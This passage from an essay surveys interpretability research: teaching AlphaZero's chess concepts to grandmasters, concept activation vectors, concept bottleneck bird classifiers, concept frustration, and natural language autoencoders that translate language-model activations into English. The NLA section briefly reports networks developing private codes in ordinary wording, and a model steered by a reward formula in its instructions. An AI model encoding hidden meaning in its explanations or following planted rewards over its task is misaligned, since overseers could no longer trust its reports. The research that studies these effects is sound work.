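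If the cue came from how the images were processed, it would be an artefact. William Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings such as contrast and field of view influence networks' predictions of race from chest X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but race much less well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. Neither finding fully explains the chest X-ray results, where networks did well across hospitals, so it is still unclear what they respond to. But explaining an artefact of contrast or field of view would require no new concept, since radiographers adjust both every day.

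The cue may also be a concept that people have yet to learn, and researchers could find out by trying to teach it. They could show people pairs of real and altered X-rays and then test them on new ones, much as chess grandmasters have studied positions chosen to convey ideas from the program AlphaZero. Success would show that people can learn the cue, but failure might only mean that the teaching was poor or too short. If the cue turned out to be 55 faint differences in texture, a radiologist could understand each of them and still be unable to add them up by eye.

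## AlphaZero's chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Researchers have tried this kind of teaching test with chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 that plays far better than any person.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, follows the promising ones many moves deep, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. The engineers gave the program the rules of chess but no human games. The network started with random weights. The program then played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search would select and the result of each game. Nothing in this process required the network to use the concepts chess players use.

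### Human concepts in the network

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts anyway. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested for concepts that programmers can calculate from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They used parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 concepts they coded themselves. For each concept, they fitted a concept vector to labelled positions and tested its predictions on new positions. They did this at every layer and at many stages of training.

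The predictions were mostly poor until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. They were also better in deeper layers, up to about the tenth. The same method worked much less well on the raw position or on an untrained network, so training had made the concepts easier to extract. Among the errors were 12 positions where the prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. White could capture Black's queen in all 12, so the network had apparently taken the coming capture into account.

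The match with human concepts was imperfect. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier and then harder to predict from the network's activations. Its measure of material, the total value of each side's pieces, also became harder to predict from the later layers. In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues warned that if a strong network's representations bore no resemblance to human concepts, people would have trouble understanding faithful explanations of it. They found considerable resemblance, but only to concepts that people had already programmed.

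### Finding a concept nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. They used a picture from a 2022 talk by Been Kim, one of the team. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described what humans and machines represent as two overlapping regions, and wanted to enlarge the overlap. Her example of something only a machine represented was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators found very strange.

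Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the other. They hoped that these positions would involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late. For each one, they compared the line of play that the search chose with a line it considered and rejected. If a concept motivated the choice, its reading should be higher along the chosen line. They therefore looked for the vector v with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries, ignoring minus signs) that satisfied

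v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the rejected one. A vector of zeros would satisfy this as written, so in practice the search needs some minimum gap between the two readings.

Suppose activations have three numbers and the gap must be at least 1. The chosen line produces (1, 2, 0) and then (1, 3, 1), while the rejected line produces (1, 1, 0) and then (2, 1, 1). The smallest v that works is (0, 1, 0), which gives readings of 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one. Keeping v small tends to set most of its entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers added rejected lines that branched off later, to rule out more accidental solutions. They also reversed the inequality to look for plans that succeed by preventing something.

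The layer that Schut and colleagues studied most has 16,384 numbers, so a vector can easily fit a few lines of play by accident. They used two filters to discard such vectors and those that represented familiar ideas.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. Neither network used search, so the student could not succeed by calculating further ahead. For the concepts shown in the paper, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have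 taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The other filter tested whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and as many from grandmasters' games. In the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set:

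novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

For example, a concept might have the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). If activations from human games varied only in their first two numbers, the closest copy built from them would be (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If activations from AlphaZero's games varied in the first and third numbers, the copy would be exact, and the novelty score would be 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the previous one, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both.

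A high novelty score means that a pattern of activity is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. Grandmasters may still know the idea, since players know many ideas that they rarely get to use or don't trust enough to play.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues wanted players at the limit of human chess knowledge because they thought only such players would be ready to learn something beyond it.

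Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

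| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. The study tested 13 concepts, with a different set for each player. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

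In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which brings out a piece and helps control the centre, as players learn to do early on. AlphaZero moved the same bishop to g5. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White takes an extra move to reach the grandmaster's square, but provokes the pawn move. A few moves later, after exchanges in the centre, White lets Black take the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Players who give up a queen usually want something immediate in return, but White carries on developing. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost without that pawn move.

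In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving where the pieces stand. That description would fit many ordinary games. They admit that it may not capture the concept fully and that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which clarifies the concept a little. Like the grandmasters, the pathologists who learned to recognise tumour cells beside fat learned from examples,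 but they had a description of what to look for.

The researchers give a fairly modest explanation of what the players learned: AlphaZero often combines familiar chess ideas in ways that break human rules of thumb. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They suggest that people decide too early which ideas matter in a given kind of position. Hewitt and colleagues read the study as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable. The evidence that they were alien is weaker, because players already knew about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. The novelty may lie in knowing when to combine such ideas. That knowledge can still be a learnable concept, because nobody has put it into words.

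### Whether they learned the concepts

With only four players, luck could explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but the reported error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and changed by whole numbers of puzzles, an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. Even that overstates the evidence, because it treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent when they all came from the same four players. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

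The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. By the third phase, the players had practised on a dozen or more puzzles and seen a good deal of AlphaZero's style, so they may have learned only that a natural-looking move was probably wrong. Schut and colleagues accept that this could have contributed, but argue that top players look for unobvious moves anyway. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before attempting the same final puzzles. The researchers had made this comparison with their student networks. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster on new examples than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was general even for networks.

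It is also unclear whether choosing the right move shows that a player has the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test for a superhuman chess concept, in which a person tries to predict the concept's value in new positions. Someone who has a concept should also recognise where it doesn't apply, but every puzzle in the grandmasters' final phase was an example of a concept they had studied. Including similar positions where AlphaZero prefers the natural move would have revealed whether a player had merely started to prefer strange moves.

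The players can learn the concepts without having words for them, just as the baker can. Schut and colleagues chose to teach with puzzles partly to avoid inventing a language for AlphaZero's concepts. But a grandmaster who has learned a concept this way can't easily pass it on or check that another grandmaster has learned the same one.

The study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero represents, because the first filter removed whatever the student network failed to learn from a small set of examples. Many of the discarded vectors were probably noise or applied to only one position, but the filter would also have removed any real concept that was very hard to teach, and these are the concepts most relevant to premise 3. The filter also used a network to predict what people can learn, so it may have discarded some concepts that grandmasters would have found easy. Scores fell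 on two concepts, but this doesn't show that people can't learn them, because with only four puzzles before and four after, one unlucky guess could account for the drop.

Grandmasters could come to understand chess better without understanding AlphaZero. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), treats verifying that a concept influences the model's behaviour as a separate stage. But neither filter tested whether altering a vector inside AlphaZero would change its move.

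### Later work in chess and Go

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to explain a chess program's moves in words. Their test included a kind of negative example that the grandmasters' test lacked. They took 100 positions from master games and used a recent version of Stockfish to continue play after its best move and after a weaker one. They gave a language model four boards that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker one, and asked it to find a motif, a property present in the first group and absent from the second, and write it as a short program. They then tested the motif on new boards from both groups and on "nearby negatives", boards where play had begun with the best move but later gone wrong. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of board.

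Language models did badly when asked directly. A typical motif was that Black has a pawn on d6, which distinguished the boards the model had seen but was also true of a similar board where the advantage was gone. Press and Golubev got better results by having each model build a collection of motifs, keeping only those more common in winning than in losing positions among 200,000 examples. This raised the average score of the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, from 3.1% to 29.6%, still below the roughly 35% that a program would average by tossing a coin to answer true or false.

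Most of the motifs came from ordinary chess knowledge, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. When the researchers used the test answers to pick the best available motif for each position, the average rose to 66%, so the collections often contained a good explanation that the method failed to select. The rest of Stockfish's advantage therefore does not necessarily lie in concepts people lack. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new one in 59.9% of 232 choices. The margin of error runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so this preference could be chance. Press and Golubev do not claim that their explanations reproduce the program's reasoning.

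In Go, professionals have been learning from programs for a decade, mostly without anyone extracting concepts for them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot mentions a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human play had improved as a result. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for a change in style. They used the program KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point of the board, and measured how much control of one area depended on others. They found that professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled and interdependent than earlier professionals did, nearly as much as a strong program does.

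This record has no comparison group, so it can't show that studying programs caused the change. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, though it was sharpest just after that match. Professionals still make more mistakes as fights accumulate late in the middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low, so professionals may have adopted the programs' style without everything that makes it work.

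Go players' own accounts suggest that much of what they learn from programs is hard to express. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a press article excerpted on a chess forum, quotes a player who says that studying a program is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". In the same article, Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. If she is right, players may be able to apply some of the programs' concepts in new games without being able to use them in an explanation.

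## A bird classifier confined to human concepts

Go professionals can learn from a program for years and still have no words for much of what they have learned. Engineers can instead start with a list of concepts people already have. They can then measure how a trained network responds to each concept, or build a network that can use only the concepts on the list.

### Stripes and zebras

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described a network as working in a space of activations and a person as working in a space of human concepts. They defined an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second, and accepted that such a function might leave parts of the network unexplained.

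Their method starts from a concept vector, fitted to separate examples of a concept from random pictures, which they called a concept activation vector. Suppose an analyst has such a vector, v, for stripes and wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. She measures how fast the network's zebra score changes when she pushes an activation in the direction v:

sensitivity = g · v

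Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. With the earlier stripe direction, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a photograph with g = (2, −1, 1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, so moving the activation by 0.1 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.2. Another photograph, with g = (−1, 3, 0.5), has a sensitivity of −0.2. The overall score for stripes is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

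Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and kept a concept only if its average score differed reliably from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for zebras, as did red for fire engines. They also examined a network that graded eye disease caused by diabetes and often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. Its "mild" grade was sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with more advanced disease, and the doctor they consulted said she would like the network to give that sign less weight.

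Later researchers found the scores less dependable than this suggests. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a common way of fitting the vector can produce arbitrary scores for a concept the network is insensitive to. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) showed that vectors for different concepts can be entangled, and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces some of the instability to counting only whether each sensitivity is above zero, which treats a tiny positive value like a large one.

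Even a dependable score covers only the concepts that someone thought to test.

### Attributes first, species second

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to use the listed concepts. They had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and a list of 112 yes-or-no attributes such as having red wings. The first stage of the network, g, turns a photograph x into one score per attribute. The second stage, f, predicts the species from those scores and never receives the photograph:

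species = f(g(x))

They trained the two stages in three ways. In the independent version, the second stage learns from the correct attributes. In the sequential version, it learns from the scores that a finished first stage produces. In the joint version, both stages learn together, and the training minimises

error on species + λ × error on attributes

where λ sets how much the attributes matter. The unrestricted network learned species directly, and Koh and colleagues then fitted simple classifiers to its activations to see how well they could read off the attributes.

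| Network | Species correct | Attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |

A person can also correct this kind of network. Koh and colleagues give examples where changing one attribute was enough to put the species right. To see how this works, imagine a photograph of a northern cardinal whose crest is hard to make out against dark leaves. The first stage gives 1 for red plumage, 0 for a crest and 1 for a thick bill. The second stage then adds up weighted attributes for each species (the weights here are invented):

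cardinal: (2 × red) + (3 × crest) + (1 × thick bill) = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3

summer tanager: (3 × red) − (2 × crest) + (1 × thick bill) = 3 − 0 + 1 = 4

The network classifies the bird as a summer tanager, which is also red but has no crest. A birdwatcher notices the crest and changes its value to 1. The cardinal's total rises to 6, the tanager's falls to 2, and the classification changes to "cardinal". She only needs to know what a crest is to make this correction, even if she has never heard of either species.

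Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by having a program fill in the right attributes, and several corrections raised accuracy substantially. *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) used a similar bird classifier as a baseline, and corrections raised that classifier's accuracy from 80.04% to 89.41%. These gains are probably larger than a person could achieve. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had in the data. A "correct" attribute was therefore one typical of the bird's species, so each correction gave the model information about which species it was.

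Identifying birds through their attributes also made the network less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training (all robins might appear against the sky, for example), then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network identified the species correctly 37.3% of the time, and the joint version 51.8%. Because many species share each attribute, an attribute is less closely tied to any one background than a species is.

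### What the scores carry besides their names

Scoring an attribute, instead of marking it present or absent, can distinguish two species that both have it. For one bird, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) lists scores of 0.9097 for a notched tail, 0.808 for a plain breast and 0.1 for rounded wings. Suppose two species have yellow breasts, but the first stage usually scores one at 0.97 for this attribute and the other at 0.88 because their wings differ in some way that is not on the list. The second stage can learn to tell them apart by whether the score is above 0.93, an effect researchers call leakage. A person who reads the explanation finds "yellow breast" in both cases and cannot see why the answers differ.

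In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used a model's scores for two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The right answer to both questions is no for all those other digits, so the two concepts are useless for the task. Predictions from the scores still beat chance, which means the scores carried information beyond the two concepts.

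Koh and colleagues had already seen a related effect in a joint network that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained it with a very small λ, which put little weight on predicting the listed concepts correctly. Replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse. The true values should have helped if the scores had represented only the listed concepts. Leakage may also explain part of the joint bird network's lead over the independent one. But the sequential network could also use leaked information and had no such lead, so the advantage seems to depend on letting the second stage reshape the scores during training.

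The first stage can also get an attribute right for the wrong reason. In 2021 Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of a photograph affected each attribute score, and often these were not the part of the bird that the attribute describes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which examines the same collection of bird photographs, warns that a network may predict "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole. Koh and colleagues' labels make this easy, because a network that recognised the species first could then output that species' attributes. Corrections then stop working as intended, because the second stage has learned to use the beak score as evidence about the species. When a birdwatcher changes the score after looking at the beak, the effect no longer reflects her judgement about the beak.

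One repair is to round every score to yes or no, which removes the decimals. The network then loses accuracy if the list of attributes is incomplete, and it could still pass on information through the attributes it gets wrong. Koh and colleagues tried a milder change, converting the joint network's scores into probabilities. This made corrections more effective but lowered species accuracy from 80.1% to 77.6%. If attributes are predicted from the wrong evidence, researchers can compute each score from a small patch of the photograph and check whether the beak score is highest at the beak.

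Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022) combined yes-or-no concepts with a side channel, a separate route for information that the listed concepts leave out. The network can then use this information without encoding it in the concept scores, but part of its reasoning no longer corresponds to named concepts. Koh and colleagues had pointed out that a side channel may also carry its own version of a listed concept, so a person who corrects the concept changes only one of the two versions.

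*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that measures what the list misses. The method rewrites each input as a weighted sum of elements from a fixed dictionary plus a leftover, then calculates how much each element contributed to the network's answer. The network still receives exactly the original input, so its answer does not change. The paper compares two dictionaries on handwritten digits. One contains about 10,000 simple patterns, each with a known angle, size and position. The other contains 800 patterns that a program learned from the digits and that have no such description. The describable patterns left nearly twice as much error (0.032 against 0.017), even though there were over twelve times as many of them.

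Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how engineers design models and can be avoided. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A model is interpretable to her if each concept means the same in the model as it does to her, if only the concepts affect its answer, and if it combines them in ways she can follow. The second condition rules out leakage. They report language models that meet these conditions and perform as well as comparable opaque ones. If this result holds up, a fixed vocabulary may reduce accuracy less than the bird experiments suggest, but someone still has to choose the vocabulary.

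### A missing concept that upsets the others

Leaving a concept off the list can also distort the concepts that are on it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the earth is flat and describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who goes down towards the centre of the earth gets closer to both poles. Without the concept of depth, she can't make sense of how her two concepts are related.

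To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions that a bottleneck network learns for its listed concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activations. Let z be the similarity between two listed concepts, from −1 to 1, and let s₁ and s₂ be their similarities to one of the autoencoder's features. The two concepts and the feature are frustrated if z and s₁ × s₂ have opposite signs. In the flat-earth case, z might be −0.5, since the two distances oppose each other, and their similarities to depth might be −0.6 and −0.7. The product of these similarities is +0.42, which has the opposite sign to z. The frustration between two concepts is the largest absolute value of s₁ × s₂ among all the features that conflict with z in this way.

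Ordinary similarity between directions did not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues had to give more weight to directions that affect the answer of an unrestricted network, especially where that network is undecided:

similarity(u, v) = (u · Fv) / √((u · Fu)(v · Fv))

F is a grid of weights. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of p(1 − p)gᵢgⱼ over the undecided examples, where p is the network's probability for one of two answers and g is the gradient of its score. In simulations of the flat-earth story, average frustration was 0.198 on a round earth and 0.126 on a flat one, where depth should cause no conflict. A moderate value alone is therefore weak evidence that depth is causing conflict.

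They also calculated the best accuracy anyone could get from the listed concepts, assuming that all quantities follow bell curves and combine by addition. For a yes-or-no question, it is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/U)

where S is the variation in the underlying quantity that the listed concepts can predict, and U is the variation they cannot. If they predict half of it, S equals U and the limit is 75%. If they predict three quarters, the limit is about 83%. An unlisted concept does less harm when it is correlated with listed ones in a way that lets them stand in for it. Frustration tends to work against this. In simulated data, bottleneck networks averaged 69.9% when the hidden concepts conflicted with the listed ones and 71.8% when they agreed. Unrestricted networks averaged 93.6% in both cases, so the conflict accounted for only a small part of the gap.

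The tests on real data involved telling gulls from terns and spotting sarcastic headlines. For the birds, the researchers first listed white upperparts and a gull-like shape, then added a solid wing pattern. For the headlines, they first listed positive and negative sentiment, then added how strong the sentiment was. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.5% for birds and from 72.8% to 80.5% for headlines, but neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Frustration fell in both tasks, though the drop was barely significant (p = 0.0488).

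Almost any relevant third concept might have raised accuracy, and Parisini and colleagues did not compare these concepts with a relevant one that caused no frustration. They also chose concepts that people already have and hid them from the network. In a real case, a high reading would indicate that something is missing and point to an autoencoder feature, but someone would still have to work out what the feature means.

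### How many concepts a person can use

Engineers could make the list nearly complete by adding concepts, but people can't use an explanation of unlimited length. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked people to use explanations that listed different numbers of concepts. They concluded that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Existing methods used hundreds or thousands. The bird list has 112, although an explanation of one answer could be limited to the few that decided it.

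The number of concepts may matter less than whether they fit together. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, proposed that people can predict an algorithm if its concept readily comes to mind (available), it amounts to one idea (compact), and it applies that idea as the person would (aligned). They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying how it ranked them. After practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

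People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, barely better than chance. The lowest accuracy for an algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the highest for any other was 61.6%. The complexity of the computation mattered little. One of the predictable algorithms used a large language model to rate the quality of the writing, while one of the unpredictable ones only counted commas as a share of all punctuation. That share is trivial to compute, but it did not occur to people, many of whom guessed that likes or replies were involved.

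The comma result shows how hard it is to discover a concept, even one as easy to understand as a feed's preference for commas. A fixed vocabulary solves this problem by giving readers the concepts, but it does not make an algorithm compact. Popowski and colleagues found no particular number of ingredients at which people stop coping, and pointed out that familiar combinations can become single ideas, as likes, views and reposts have become "engagement". A fixed list cannot add new combinations of this kind.

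Participants who predicted well did not always have the right explanation either. Even for the algorithms that met all three conditions, only 61% of participants explained the ranking fully or largely correctly. One participant's theory was behaviourally faithful for most of the posts she saw but wrong about the mechanism. She got 87% right by always choosing the post with fewer words, although her algorithm used likes, views and reposts.

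### Where a fixed list is enough

Restricting a network to a fixed list of concepts harms accuracy least where people already use those concepts to decide the answer. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee directly from signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. When Koh and colleagues restricted a network to ten of these signs, its typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the unrestricted network's 0.441. On birds, the restriction lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. Engineers could not build a restricted network to infer a patient's race from X-rays, as unrestricted networks can, because nobody knows which attributes to list.

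None of this refutes premise 3. A bottleneck replaces a network that may use unfamiliar concepts with one that is supposed to use only familiar ones, and it leaves the first network unexplained. People can question and correct the new network in their own terms, provided that its scores measure the concepts they are labelled with, though they lose some chances to learn from it. A restricted network could still combine listed concepts in ways that surprise experts, as AlphaZero often did with familiar chess ideas. But the network that predicted survival from slides of colorectal cancer led pathologists to look for tumour cells beside fat, which a network confined to the nine features doctors already recorded could not have done.

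## Reading a language model's activations in English

Koh and colleagues gave their bird classifier a list of concepts to use, but language models are trained without one. Researchers who want to explain a language model in familiar terms therefore have to translate its activations into English after training. Every method so far leaves part of each activation untranslated, but that part does not necessarily consist of concepts people lack.

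### Labels that fit the strongest examples

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder only for reconstructing activations accurately with few features, so it would score just as well if nobody could understand the features. The labels come afterwards, from the passages on which each feature is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces automated labelling to researchers at OpenAI, who applied it in 2023 to single neurons in the language model GPT-2. They scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text.

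As they acknowledged, this score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron responds to from a label for something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a feature responds to any polite refusal, and its twenty strongest passages all come from airlines turning down claims for compensation. The label "airline complaints" fits all twenty and will predict well in any text collection where most polite refusals come from airlines. But it will wrongly predict that the feature stays inactive on a landlord's letter politely refusing to allow a dog. Ronge and colleagues named their paper after a coffee feature that also activates on coffins, which a label written from passages about coffee wouldn't predict.

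A label that fits is also weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the method also finds interpretable patterns in networks with random weights. Some of the labeled patterns may therefore come from the input text rather than from anything the network has learned.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

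In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain activations without using a list of features. Their method, developed at Anthropic and called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two networks made from copies of the model they want to explain. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short fragments of English about it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone.

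Both networks learn to reduce the rebuilding error, the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights in the direction that reduces this error. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

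FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that h̄ is (0, 0) and the squared distance from each activation to h̄ is 1. The reconstructor rebuilds the first as (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and the second as (−0.96, 0.28), with a squared error of 0.08. The average error is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76.

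Without preparation, the two copies couldn't do this. The verbalizer wrote nonsense, because no language model has had to read an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore gave both networks a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the rebuilding error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

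Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that nothing in the training objective makes the text readable, or even connects its meaning with the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The text is kept readable by the warm start and by a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from what it was just after the warm start. The human concepts in the explanations therefore come partly from Claude's guesses about what a model would be representing. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well, even though their explanations differed in plausibility.

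The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry information unrelated to their meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

Private codes did appear in a more artificial setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained NLAs on small models that read stories built from templates, so every fact in a story was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording, as if "the cloak is red" signaled that the story took place at night. Between 53% and 89% of these false phrases affected the activation it rebuilt, but only 8% to 23% did so with a second reconstructor, trained separately.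 A high FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that the reconstructor uses words in their ordinary sense.

### A rabbit edited into a mouse

If an explanation identifies something the model uses, researchers should be able to change what the model does by editing the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

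The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout this explanation, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, scaled up the difference between the two rebuilt activations, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt "mouse" version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

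Since "mouse" appeared in the edited text, the edit might just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit mentioned no particular number. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. Its behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

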